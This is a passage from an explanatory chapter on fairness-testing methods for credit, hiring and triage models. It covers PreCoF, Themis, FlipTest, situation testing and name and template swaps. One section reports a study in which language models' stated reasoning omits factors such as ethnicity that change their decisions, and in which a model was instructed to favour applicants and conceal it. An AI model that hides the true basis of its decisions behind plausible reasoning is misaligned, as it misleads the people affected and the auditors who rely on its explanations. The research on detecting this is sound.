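The calculation is quick and doesn't require knowing the applicant's group, so a bank could run it on every decision and send those with unusually high values to a human. But it requires access to both models' internals, so journalists and most other outsiders can't use it. It also ignores signs, so it doesn't show which group loses, and the effects of two features that push the score in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

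To test the measure, Maughan and colleagues needed examples of unfair predictions. They copied every record in the training data, switched the protected attribute in each copy and trained a new model on the originals and copies together. When the two models disagreed about a person, the researchers counted the original model's prediction as probably unfair. They then measured how often an "unfair" prediction had a higher sensitivity than a "fair" one, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. The figure was between 57 and 70 per cent on Adult, depending on the attribute and the length of training, and between 75 and 79 per cent on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending.

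These results are modest, and the test used to evaluate the measure is itself doubtful. The copied records keep the same job and other features, so the new model can still discriminate through proxies, as Maughan and colleagues acknowledge. If both models rely on the same proxy, they will agree, and the test will count the prediction as fair. The measure may therefore be better or worse at finding proxies than these numbers suggest.

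### Comparing the explanations each group gets

PreCoF, a method by Goethals and colleagues, uses *counterfactual explanations* and needs no second classifier. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed a decision, such as "if you had gone to the other school, you would have passed". The tester trains the model without the protected attribute and selects everyone the model refuses. The tester then changes one feature at a time for each person, trying a range of common values, and records which features can reverse the refusal. A feature's score is the share of refused people in the protected group whose refusal can be reversed by changing that feature, minus the same share in the other group.

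In the example of the ten pupils, changing school changes the result to a pass for all four girls who failed but only one of the three boys, so school scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. IQ scores −1/3 and hobby scores 0.

Goethals and colleagues applied this to five real data sets. They then retrained each model without the highest-scoring feature and measured the percentage-point gap in favourable predictions between the groups.

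| Data set and groups | Highest-scoring feature | Gap with all features | Gap without the attribute | Gap without the feature either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: men, women | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Young offenders in Catalonia: locals, foreigners | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| US communities: non-Black, Black | Children of never-married parents | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Pupils: boys, girls | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
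| Law students: white, non-white | Admission test score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

In the Catalonia data, the method found a field that effectively recorded foreign status, and removing it nearly closed the gap while accuracy fell from 72.4 to 70.8 per cent. In the Adult data, removing marital status did almost nothing, probably because the records also had a field for family relationship, in which only men are listed as "husband". The community data had several measures of family structure, so after one was removed, the others still supplied similar information. A small change after deleting a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature was unimportant.

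PreCoF changes only one feature at a time, so it would miss a combination like pets and salary. Its scores also depend on how close people are to the cut-off. In the COMPAS data, every feature scored higher for the defendants who were not African American, because those with unfavourable predictions were closer to the cut-off and a single change more often made the prediction favourable. PreCoF also needs reasonably large groups, so Goethals and colleagues left out the German credit data. The small groups in that data are another reason to distrust the results that Cornacchia and colleagues got from it.

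### Searching for factors in a language model

A tester can go through every field in a table because the list is fixed. A loan application written in prose has no such list, and a language model could respond to its tone, its spelling or a passing mention of a church. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for factors that change a model's decisions but are missing from the reasoning it writes out before deciding. The procedure treats the target model as a black box.

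1. A program sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 texts, without seeing any of the target model's answers, and proposes concepts that might sway a biased human. For each concept it describes one edit that strengthens it and one that weakens it.
2. Another model uses these edits to write two versions of each application. A third model rates up to 100 pairs per concept for whether anything else changed, and the program drops the concept if fewer than 75 per cent are good enough.
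3. The target model decides on the original applications and gives its reasoning. The program drops any concept that more than 30 per cent of the responses cite as a reason, because such a factor isn't hidden.
4. The target model decides on both versions for a first batch of 200 applications, and the batch doubles at each later stage. McNemar's test compares how many discordant pairs favour each version.
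5. At every stage, a further model reads the reasoning in the discordant pairs. If more than 30 per cent of it cites the concept, the program drops the concept.

Testing 100 irrelevant concepts at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about five false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5 per cent by the number of concepts, so each of 100 concepts must meet a 0.05 per cent threshold. Testing the same concept at several stages also makes false alarms more likely, so the threshold is even stricter in the early stages. The program also stops testing a concept if it has less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost, and the whole study cost about $5,000, or $97 per factor found.

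They ran the procedure on seven models released in 2025, from the small open model Gemma 3 12B to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models screened 1,336 résumés for a technical job, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. The résumés came from Karvonen and Marks, who had hand-picked their cues, such as names and college affiliations.

The search produced 52 findings, although some are variants of one another, such as changing a pronoun and changing a first name. The two versions' approval rates differed by 3.4 percentage points on average, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. For 17 of the 52, the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero even though the paired test was significant, probably because the intervals treat the two versions as separate samples.

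Nobody had given the program a list of factors, and some of its findings were new. In the loan task, formal writing raised approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 points in the two Gemma models, and flawless English raised them by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models. In the hiring task, one model, QwQ-32B, favoured résumés that mentioned fluent Spanish by 4.0 points, though the job didn't require it.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested French, German and Mandarin, on four other models. Spanish had the largest effect in three of the four models, while French and German had almost none, which suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity and not just to a useful skill. But the study used only 200 pairs per language, and none of the effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

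### What the stated reasoning leaves out

In one loan application, a janitor reports an income of $156,564. When he was described as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged the income as suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When he was described as African American, it called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan. Neither answer gave ethnicity as a reason, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would see a plausible argument about income in both. The model ran only once on each version, so this pair could be a fluke, but across 1,490 pairs the minority version was approved 6.0 percentage points more often. The reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where the two decisions differed.

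The list of hidden factors can leave out the largest ones. In hiring, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points in the model that was checked, far more than any of the 52 findings, but the program left it out because 79 per cent of the responses mentioned it openly. The program also found no hidden factors for Grok 4.1 Fast in the university task, mainly because Grok's responses mention applicants' backgrounds so often that the program dropped 87 per cent of the concepts at the start. Grok's responses disclose more of the factors it uses, but its decisions are not necessarily less biased.

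The model that checks the reasoning also makes mistakes. It agreed with human judges on 84 of 100 examples, and most of its errors were marking a concept as cited when the humans had not. Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to favour certain applicants and conceal this. The program caught 34 of the 40 secret biases and missed the other six because the checking model wrongly marked them as mentioned in the reasoning.

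The search can't find a factor that nobody proposes, and its findings vary between runs. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, it found an effect of gender in all five, English proficiency in four and minority ethnicity in only two.

### From a factor to a fair complaint

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, and say that a finding should be treated as a candidate for further audit. Some hidden factors are legitimate. In an additional run on an older model, the only hidden factor the program reported was loan size relative to income, which a sensible lender would consider.

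It is less clear whether writing formality is a proxy. The program shows that the Gemma models use it, which is one of the two conditions for proxy bias, but does not show that formality carries information about a protected attribute. To establish that, the tester would need to check whether some groups of the bank's real applicants write less formally than others. If they do, the bank could still argue that formal writing predicts repayment, although that seems a hard case to make.

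The tester should first make sure that the factor was formality. When a language model rewrites an application, it often changes more than it should. A version meant to show a more prestigious school also changed a two-year degree to a bachelor's degree. Shortening a résumé removed achievements, and making an applicant older added years of experience. The quality check in the second step dropped 235 of 556 concepts for such reasons, including 167 of 257 in hiring.

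Some problems get through. One author rated 75 of the pairs by hand on a five-point scale, and 80 per cent of those ratings were within one point of the model's. But a pair needs a 4 to pass, so a one-point difference can decide whether it passes.

Arcuschin and colleagues' example for formality changes more than the tone. Both versions ask for $73,937 for a holiday. In the casual one, which Gemma 3 27B refused, the applicant wants to relax and have a great time. In the formal one, which it approved, the holiday is for the applicant's family, and the applicant has been managing money "diligently" instead of being "pretty good" at it. The model may have responded to the family or to the claim of diligence. A tester could separate these from tone by running a casual version that mentions the family and a formal one that doesn't.

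## Altering data records and comparing similar ones

Rewriting a prose application tends to change more than the tester intended. Altering a table of records seems safer, because the tester can change one column, keep the others fixed and run the model again. If the bank's records have a column for sex, the simplest test swaps the two values in every record and counts how many decisions change.

### Themis and the guided searches

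In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) automated this test in a tool called Themis. The tester supplies the program to test, a list of its input columns with their possible values, and an acceptable margin of error. Themis doesn't need real applicants. It estimates the *causal discrimination score*, the share of possible inputs for which changing only the chosen columns can change the decision. It works in four steps.

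1. Fill in a record at random from the permitted values.
2. Run the program on that record and on the records that differ from it only in the chosen columns.
3. Count the record as soon as one of the others gets a different decision.
4. Repeat until the margin of error is small enough.

The margin of error is z√(p(1 − p)/r), where p is the share measured so far, r is the number of random records tried, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Measuring a share of about 11 per cent to within one percentage point takes roughly 3,800 records.

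The score can detect unequal treatment that does not show up in approval rates. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, a lender approves a random 30 per cent of purple applicants and the 30 per cent of green applicants with the most savings. Both groups have the same approval rate, but the lender considers savings only for green applicants.

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 prediction programs trained on the Adult census records or the German credit data. Twelve of them came from research on avoiding discrimination. One of these, a decision tree designed to be fair to both sexes, predicted high incomes for men and women at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. But altering only the sex changed its prediction for 11.27 per cent of records, and altering only the race changed it for 38.40 per cent.

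Galhotra and colleagues prove that the causal score can't be lower than the gap in rates between groups, yet for one program they report a causal score of 7.20 per cent and a gap of 8.90 per cent, presumably because of sampling error. The score also rises automatically as columns are added. The decision tree scored 77.2 per cent for sex, marital status and race together, which Galhotra and colleagues interpret as severe discrimination within subgroups. But the separate scores for the three columns add up to 83.9 per cent, so the combined score could be this high without any discrimination specific to subgroups.

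Testing random records is a slow way to find discrimination in a model that rarely discriminates, so later tools guide the search. *MAFT* (2024) describes a typical procedure. The program groups the original records into clusters and takes starting records from each cluster in turn. If changing a record's protected attribute changes the decision, the program saves the record. Otherwise, it alters the other columns slightly and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Another tool, ADF, uses the model's gradients to search near the decision boundary, according to *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025).

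*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) defines the goal of these searches as finding as many distinct discriminatory records as possible, so the resulting count is not a flip rate. Suppose a search finds 5,000 discordant pairs for the bank's model by concentrating on scores close to the 0.60 cut-off. The developers can use those pairs to repair the model, but they can't tell from them whether the problem affects one applicant in ten or one in ten thousand. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) similarly criticizes these searches for typically reporting that discriminatory cases exist without testing whether the groups differ by more than chance.

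Themis's score is a share of all possible records, most of which don't resemble anyone who would apply for a loan. Galhotra and colleagues offer a version of the score for a bank's actual customers. This version requires either realistic test records or a description of how common each kind of applicant is.

### Impossible records

Editing a real applicant's record can still produce one that no real person could have. In the Adult data, only men have the entry "husband" in the family relationship column, so changing only a husband's sex produces a record of a female husband.

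*FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how changing only one attribute can mislead. A model predicted an income above $50,000 for a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and was recorded as a "husband". Changing only his sex lowered the prediction to below $50,000, but also changing "husband" to "wife" brought it back above $50,000. The simple test would have counted the drop as discrimination by sex, even though the model gave the same prediction for the husband and the wife.

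The model had no female husbands to learn from, so its predictions for them could be almost anything without lowering its accuracy on the training data. A changed prediction for a female husband shows that the model uses the sex column, but not that any real woman would get a worse prediction than a similar man.

An unrealistic edit can also hide discrimination. Yu and colleagues took 100 random test cases and adjusted the related columns by hand. The simple switch had wrongly signalled discrimination in 20.4 per cent of the cases where the adjusted record got the same prediction as the original, and had missed it in 27.5 per cent of those where the prediction differed. These rates depend on the researchers' judgement about what to adjust.

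People differ in how they judge altered records. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to change a man's record into a woman's and look for a version that received a worse prediction. Nine succeeded, after changing between two and seven features. Other students reviewed these versions and judged them realistic in all twelve reviews, but in six they said the new person was no longer close enough to the original. The students also disagreed about whether someone who had separated could still be a "husband" or "wife".

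*TabChange* (Dahal, Lei and colleagues, 2026) automates the adjustment. The program first calculates mutual information, a measure of how much one column reveals about another, between the protected attribute and the other columns. If it is low, the program changes only the protected attribute. If it is high, a neural network compresses each record into a code, and a second network predicts the protected attribute from that code. Training continues until the code reveals as little as possible about the attribute. A decoder then rebuilds the record from the code and the attribute's new value.

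In 8 of 11 tests that changed a single attribute, this method produced a higher share of records that were both realistic and closer to the original than the rival methods did. But a realistic record may still be the wrong comparison. If the program changes a husband to a wife and also cuts her working hours, a drop in her score could come from the shorter hours. The tester can check this by cutting only the hours in the husband's record and scoring it again.

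Despite these problems, switching one column remains common. *Fairness Invariants* (2026), for example, uses it to create counterfactual pairs, with a version of Themis as one of its search tools.

### FlipTest

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) matches each member of one group with a plausible counterpart in the other. It uses *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another while keeping the total change, by some chosen measure, as small as possible. With equal numbers of women and men, it matches each woman with a different man in the way that minimizes the sum of the squared distances between matched people.

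Suppose three women have savings of 2, 4 and 6 thousand pounds, and three men have savings of 4, 6 and 8 thousand. FlipTest matches them in order of savings because this gives the smallest sum of squared differences. Each pair is 2 apart, so the sum is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Matching the people with equal savings would leave the woman with 2 thousand to match with the man with 8 thousand, giving a sum of 36. If the bank lends to anyone with at least 5 thousand, it refuses the woman with 4 thousand and approves her counterpart with 6 thousand. In each of the other two pairs, both people get the same decision.

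Exact matching is slow for large data sets, and the matches can change a great deal when the sample changes. It also gives no counterpart for a person outside the sample. Black and colleagues therefore train a neural network, the generator, to approximate it. The generator G turns a woman's record x into a record like a man's, while a second network, D, learns to tell the results from real men's records. The generator's training minimises

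average of D(G(x)) + λ × average of c(x, G(x))

where D gives higher values to less convincing records, c is the cost of the match, and λ sets how much the cost counts. The full test goes as follows.

1. Train the generator on records from both groups.
2. Run the model under test on each woman's record and on her counterpart's.
3. Collect the women whose decision differs from their counterpart's, a set that Black and colleagues call the *flipset*.
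4. Divide the flipset into women who did worse than their counterparts and women who did better, and compare the sizes of the two parts.
5. Compare the women in each part with all the women, to see which kinds of women the model affects.
6. Rank the features by how much, and how consistently, the women in each part differ from their counterparts.

If matching is exact and the groups are equally large, the two parts are the same size if and only if the model approves equal numbers of women and men. Comparing their sizes therefore gives no more information than comparing approval rates. The test is useful because it also shows the total number of flips, who is affected and which features separate them from their counterparts.

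Black and colleagues tested FlipTest on a model they had deliberately biased. The model used Chicago arrest records to predict who was at high risk of involvement in a shooting, and gave extra weight to drug arrests, which were more common among the Black people in the data. Of the 3,683 Black people the model rated high-risk, 1,290 had white counterparts it rated low-risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 low-risk Black people had high-risk counterparts. FlipTest ranked drug arrests first among the features, so it had found the bias the researchers had put in.

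They also tested a hiring model on invented data about work experience and hair length. An earlier study had used the data to show how a model can equalise hiring rates by rewarding long hair. The model hired 27 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. Among 10,000 women, 1,215 were hired when their counterparts were not, and 715 were rejected when their counterparts were hired. These 715 women tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman.

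The approximation also introduces error. The two parts of the flipset differ by 500 women, but with exact matching they would differ by about 300, the gap between the hiring rates.

Black and colleagues tested how many flips come from approximation error by giving two groups identical distributions of the features the model used. Exact matching with unlimited data would have produced no flips, but their approximation flipped about 3 per cent of both the favourable and the unfavourable decisions. In the Chicago test it flipped 35 per cent of the high-risk ratings, so approximation error probably doesn't explain most of those flips.

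Another check is to train a second generator in the opposite direction and see whether it gives similar results. This check failed when Black and colleagues compared only people whose recorded risk was high. Mapping Black people to white counterparts changed 216 ratings from high to low and 102 from low to high, but the reverse mapping gave 0 and 190. The high-risk group included fewer than 700 white people, nearly all of them young. The generator had matched some older Black people with younger white people, and the model gave these white counterparts higher risk ratings because it relied heavily on age.

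A counterpart is also not the person someone would have been in another group. Black and colleagues compared their mapping with the causal model that Kusner and colleagues built for law students, and found flipsets of 835 and 811 people. The similar sizes are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The classifier used race directly and predicted that no Black student would finish in the top half of the class, so the two methods only had to produce similar numbers of white counterparts who were predicted to finish there.

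### Comparing real neighbours

FlipTest and column switching require the tester to run the model on new records. A tester who has only a file of past decisions, perhaps made by loan officers, can instead use *situation testing*, which compares the decisions for real people who resemble each other. Luong and colleagues turned it into an algorithm in 2011.

Alvarez and Ruggieri describe a distance for comparing two people's records. For a number, such as income, the distance is the difference between the two values divided by the range in the data. For a category, such as housing type, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The overall distance is the average across all features except the protected attribute.

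Suppose two applicants' incomes differ by 6,000 in data with an income range of 60,000, and their savings differ by 2,000 in a range of 10,000. One rents and the other owns a home. The distance between the applicants is (0.1 + 0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.43. Most of it comes from housing, because the difference between renting and owning counts as much as the difference between the lowest and highest incomes in the data.

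For a woman who complains about a refusal, the tester finds the k women and the k men nearest to her. The measure of discrimination is the difference in their refusal rates:

Δp = p_w − p_m

The tester compares this difference with a threshold, τ, the largest that the tester or a court will accept. Alvarez and Ruggieri set τ to zero in their experiments.

Take ten neighbours from each group, and suppose the bank refused six of the women and two of the men. Then Δp = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The approximate 95 per cent interval is

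0.4 ± 1.96 × √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8)/10) = 0.4 ± 0.39

which runs from 0.01 to 0.79. It only just excludes zero. If the bank had refused five of the women instead of six, the interval would run from −0.10 to 0.70. The approximation is also poor for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests.

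The conclusion also depends on the threshold. If a court accepted differences of up to 0.1, the estimate of 0.4 would exceed the threshold, but the interval would still include 0.1. Alvarez and Ruggieri use a one-sided interval because they only want to know whether women do worse. Its lower limit here is 0.07, which is also below 0.1.

More neighbours would narrow the interval, but each extra one is less similar to the woman who complained. With 30 in each group and the same refusal rates, the interval would run from 0.17 to 0.63. Thirty is a common number in the legal procedure that gave situation testing its name, and *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) used 32.

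### Neighbours of the counterfactual person

If women earn less because of discrimination elsewhere, comparing a woman with men on the same salary leaves that disadvantage out. Alvarez and Ruggieri's *counterfactual situation testing* keeps the same group of women but chooses the men differently. It uses a causal model to estimate the record the woman would have had as a man, then finds the real men nearest to that record.

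They tried this on 5,000 invented loan applicants, including 1,712 women, and on Kusner and colleagues' law students. For the students, they invented an admissions rule based on college grades and entrance-exam scores. The table gives the number of people each method flagged with 15 neighbours per group. The last column counts people whom the rule refused but whose own counterfactual record it would have accepted.

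| Test | Situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing | Own counterfactual only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, women | 55 | 288 | 376 |
| Law school, non-white applicants | 33 | 256 | 231 |
| Law school, women | 77 | 78 | 56 |

In the loan data, the causal model gives women lower salaries and bank balances than they would have had as men. For the cases that only the counterfactual version flagged, the rule refused 92 per cent of similar women and 99 per cent of similar men, but only 5 per cent of the men similar to the counterfactual records. Those men earned $96,898 on average, compared with $86,332 for the women.

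The two kinds of situation testing gave almost the same result for women in the law-school data. The estimated links between sex and academic scores are weak in that data, so a woman's counterfactual record is close to her real one.

Comparing groups of neighbours also shows whether one person's result is typical. In the loan data, the rule refused one woman but would have approved her counterfactual record, which counts as a failure of counterfactual fairness. But it refused all fifteen men nearest to that record. With the woman and her counterfactual included in their respective groups, the refusal rates differed by only 0.06, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.18.

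The method can also flag people who were treated well. Another woman and her counterfactual both got the loan, but the rule refused half of the women in her group and none of the men in the other group. Alvarez and Ruggieri count this as potential discrimination against her. It seems better to call it evidence about women with records like hers, since she got the loan.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested race and sex together. Separate tests for race and for sex both flagged the same 8 non-white women, while a combined test for being a non-white woman flagged 130. For the women flagged only by the combined test, average refusal rates differed little in the test for sex (96 and 94 per cent) but greatly in the test for race (93 and 23 per cent). A rule that requires proof of both race and sex discrimination would therefore miss these women. Alvarez and Ruggieri say that EU law recognises claims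 of discrimination on several separate grounds but not on a combination of them.

All the counterfactual results depend on the causal model. A tester who assumes that being a woman lowers salary will probably find discrimination at a bank that lends according to salary. Alvarez and Ruggieri admit that this can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they reply that a finding is only initial evidence and that the bank can still argue that it needs to consider salary.

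### Chosen similarity and the choice of method

A test that compares similar people can miss a difference between groups entirely, depending on how it defines similarity. Black and colleagues invented two groups, one with more prior arrests than the other, and a model that rated risk using only the number of arrests. It rated about 66 per cent of the group with more arrests as high-risk, and about 38 per cent of the other. Comparing people with the same number of arrests shows no difference, because the model gives them the same rating. FlipTest matched people with different numbers of arrests and found 2,572 flips among 10,000 people, all to the disadvantage of the group with more arrests. Which result matters depends on whether arrests are a fair basis for the rating.

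Poor matches can also create a difference in outcomes. Alvarez and Ruggieri's invented bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance exceeded $225,000. The rule did not use sex. Ordinary situation testing still flagged 55 women, because their male neighbours earned slightly more on average ($96,182 against $94,372) and some of those men fell on the other side of the cut-off. With 250 neighbours per group, it flagged 204 women. If the groups grew to include everyone, the test would measure the overall gap in refusal rates between women and men.

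A tester should therefore compare the average income and savings of the two groups of neighbours before comparing their refusals. Setting a maximum distance also helps, although some people will then have too few neighbours to test.

Switching the protected attribute is the best place to start if the tester can run the model and the attribute is one of its inputs. The tester should also change any other value that contradicts the new one, such as "husband" in a record switched to female, and discard records that still look impossible. A guided search is more useful to developers who want examples of a fault to repair than to anyone who needs to know how often the fault occurs.

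FlipTest suits a model that doesn't take the protected attribute as an input, if both groups are large enough to train the generator. It can point to features worth investigating, but the tester must then change those features directly to find out whether the model uses them. Situation testing is the natural choice when only past decisions are available. Its counterfactual version makes sense when the people involved can agree on a causal model, and the test is worth repeating with any other causal model they consider plausible.

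A tester could run situation testing on the bank's loan decisions twice, once with postcode in the distance measure and once without. Suppose Black applicants are refused at the same rate as similar White applicants when postcode is included, but more often when it is left out. The gap is then associated with postcode, and the bank would have to explain why postcode is a fair reason to refuse a loan.

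## Altering names, dialect and other signals in text and images

A loan application written as a letter may indicate the applicant's sex in several places, such as the name at the top, a "she" in the employer's reference and a mention of a husband, rather than in a single column. The tester has to find and change all of these while keeping the income, the debts and the tone of the letter the same.

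### Templates, word swaps and rewriting

The easiest way to control the wording is to use a template, a fixed text with gaps. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used one to test how five language models rate the urgency of emergency patients. The first line gives a name, an age and a gender. The rest describes the patient's complaint, vital signs, history and medicines, mostly taken from the records of a Boston hospital. These records contain no names, so Young and Matthews gave each patient a first name typical of their recorded race and gender. For the second version of a case, they switched the gender and chose a name typical of the new gender and the same race.

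Swapping words in existing text gives more variety, but simple replacement rules produce errors. "Her" becomes "his" in "her salary" but "him" in "the bank refused her", so a list with one replacement per word will get some sentences wrong. If the applicant's sister guaranteed an earlier loan, a program that replaces every "she" will change the sister's pronouns too. A list of pronouns and titles will also miss "maternity leave", which then looks odd in a man's application.

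A language model can do most of this work. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used two models to build 2,582 pairs of prompts. Kimi K2.5 identified the main person in each prompt and replaced any explicit mention of race or gender with the alternative. If there was no mention, it added a short description to both versions, such as "black" in one and "white" in the other. It also corrected the grammar. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked that both prompts sounded natural and made sense for the group in question.

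Language models often change too much when they rewrite a text, as they did with the loan applications in Arcuschin and colleagues' study. When Demir and colleagues needed to swap demographic words in a model's answers, they used fixed rules instead, partly because another language model might have introduced other changes. An easy safeguard is to compare the two finished texts word by word and check every difference. This won't catch a leftover "she", which is the same in both versions, so the tester should also search the edited text for words that belong to the original group.

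For some texts, the right answer depends on the group. Demir and colleagues judged that both versions should get the same answer in 1,737 of their pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions. The answers should differ in 379 pairs, such as requests for lists of notable female or male filmmakers. For the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, they accepted either the same answer or different ones. A tester who required the same answer every time could therefore mistake a sensible response for bias in up to a third of the pairs.

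Young and Matthews left 22 of their 9,368 cases out of the comparison because they involved pregnancy, the prostate or another sex-specific condition. They kept cases of abdominal pain. In a young woman, this can be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy, so a nurse could reasonably treat her as more urgent than a man. That risk can't explain the result for DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the largest gap between the sexes, because when its ratings for abdominal pain differed, it gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.4 times as often as the man.

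### Too few sentences, and strange ones

A result from a template may hold only for that template's wording. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early three-step remedy for small sets of test sentences, using a small model that judged whether a film review was positive.

1. Hide one word of a review and let a language model suggest up to 20 natural replacements. Repeat this until up to three words have changed.
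2. In every resulting sentence, swap the gendered word, for example "actor" for "actress".
3. Average the change in the score over all the sentences.

If f(x) is the model's probability that sentence x is positive, the measure of bias is

B = average of [f(x with "actress") − f(x with "actor")]

The new sentences needn't mean the same as the original review. "A moving performance" can become "a dull performance", because the test always compares two sentences that share that change.

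To see whether this could reveal a hidden bias, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 34 reviews in which the swap had moved the score by less than 0.005, and the method turned them into 2.3 million sentences. Two of the reviews were for "actor" and "actress", and they produced 141,780 variants. "Actress" lowered the score slightly in the original reviews but raised it on average in the variants. The original difference was close to zero by design, so this reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. The variants also all come from the same few reviews, so they are much weaker evidence than millions of separate reviews would be.

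*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports that small changes to the wording of templates altered both the size and the direction of the measured bias on four language tasks. *Bias Beyond English* (2023) therefore recommends testing several paraphrases of each template. Having a language model write the test sentences gives more variety, but in *BiasTestGPT* (2023), such sentences and hand-written templates gave different estimates of bias in GPT-2, an early language model.

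More recent evidence is less worrying. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had models rate places on qualities such as their inhabitants' intelligence. One model, Jev-1.14, gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality, and the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.90 when the researchers named the places and varied the wording or the rating scale. This fits Gaebler and colleagues' finding that rewording barely changed the gaps between groups. For GPT-6 Luna, the changes mainly affected how often it refused to answer. When the researchers gave it coordinates and reversed the scale, its refusal rate on intelligence rose from 10 to 61 per cent. Testers should report refusals for each wording, because the cases a model still answers may not be typical.

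Explicit labels cause a different problem. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) found that models classed text about White people as negative more often than text about other groups. They suspect that the templates cause this. American writers often specify "Black president" but seldom "White president", so a template that always states the race produces a phrase that is rare in the models' training data. This hypothesis would be easy to test by replacing the labels with names, which can signal race without stating it.

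### Adding a cue or swapping one

If the original text doesn't mention race, the tester can add "Black" to it and compare the model's predictions for the two versions. Any difference could come from the word itself or from adding any word at all.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) report figures that separate the two in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. They gave language models 352 cases from a children's emergency department, first without social information and then with one line of it added. In the prompt, they told the models to ignore such details. The table shows how often the added line changed the urgency rating from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

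| Line added | Any change (%) | Less urgent (%) | More urgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 19.0 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Speaks English | 19.0 | 14.2 | 4.8 |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.9 | 8.8 | 17.1 |

Adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 19 per cent of the ratings, but adding "White" changed nearly 16 per cent, and stating that the patient spoke English changed as many as "Non-Hispanic Black" did. A tester who had added only "Non-Hispanic Black" might have reported that race changed 19 per cent of the ratings. Random variation can't be the reason for the changes, because this model gave identical answers in five runs of the same cases. Both race labels made ratings less urgent slightly more often than more urgent, by 1.7 percentage points for "White" and 2.0 for "Non-Hispanic Black". The two language lines moved the ratings in opposite directions,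 which is much better evidence that the model responded to the content of the line.

It is therefore best to make three versions: one with no cue and one for each group. Comparing the two groups' versions measures the effect of the group, and comparing either with the no-cue version measures how much the model reacts to the mention of a group. The groups' versions should be compared case by case, since two labels could each change 16 per cent of the ratings but for different patients.

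### Choosing the names

Names are less awkward than labels, but they convey more than race and sex. The earlier comparison of Bria and Tamika showed that a name can suggest social class. Names can also suggest age and foreign origin, which causes similar problems even when the names come from carefully researched lists.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses names from three published lists that record how strongly each name is associated with a race. From each list, it takes the 50 names most strongly associated with each of four groups: Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The Black women's names from one list include Bessie, Hattie and Ernestine, and the White women's names from another include Oakleigh and Brynley. Someone called Hattie is probably much older than someone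 called Oakleigh, and a model that gives health advice might respond to the age difference. The names for Black men include Mamadou and Ibrahima, which are common in West Africa. The names for White people include Kacper, which is Polish, Niamh, which is Irish, and Yitzchok, which suggests an Orthodox Jewish family.

Choosing the most racially distinctive names probably makes it harder to isolate the effect of race, because names used almost entirely by one race are often used by a smaller community within it. A tester can look up when each name was popular, how educated the mothers who chose it were, and whether people think it sounds foreign. The tester can then choose names for the two groups that are similar in these ways, even if they are somewhat less racially distinctive.

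Several names per group are also necessary. Suppose the bank's model gives the following average scores to the same 1,000 applications under six names.

| White-sounding name | Score | Black-sounding name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | 0.62 | Darnell | 0.59 |
| Todd | 0.60 | Tyrone | 0.57 |
| Brad | 0.58 | Jamal | 0.55 |

The average gap is 0.03. A tester who used only Greg and Jamal would have reported a gap of 0.07, and one who used only Brad and Darnell would have reported a gap of 0.01 in Darnell's favour. Running another 1,000 applications would give more precise scores for these six names, but the tester would need more names to find out whether the gap extends beyond them.

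### Changing the name within a group

A swap from Greg to Emily changes both the name and the gender it conveys. To separate the two effects, the tester can replace a name with another that conveys the same race and gender. This edit serves as a baseline because it shows how much the model reacts to a change of name alone.

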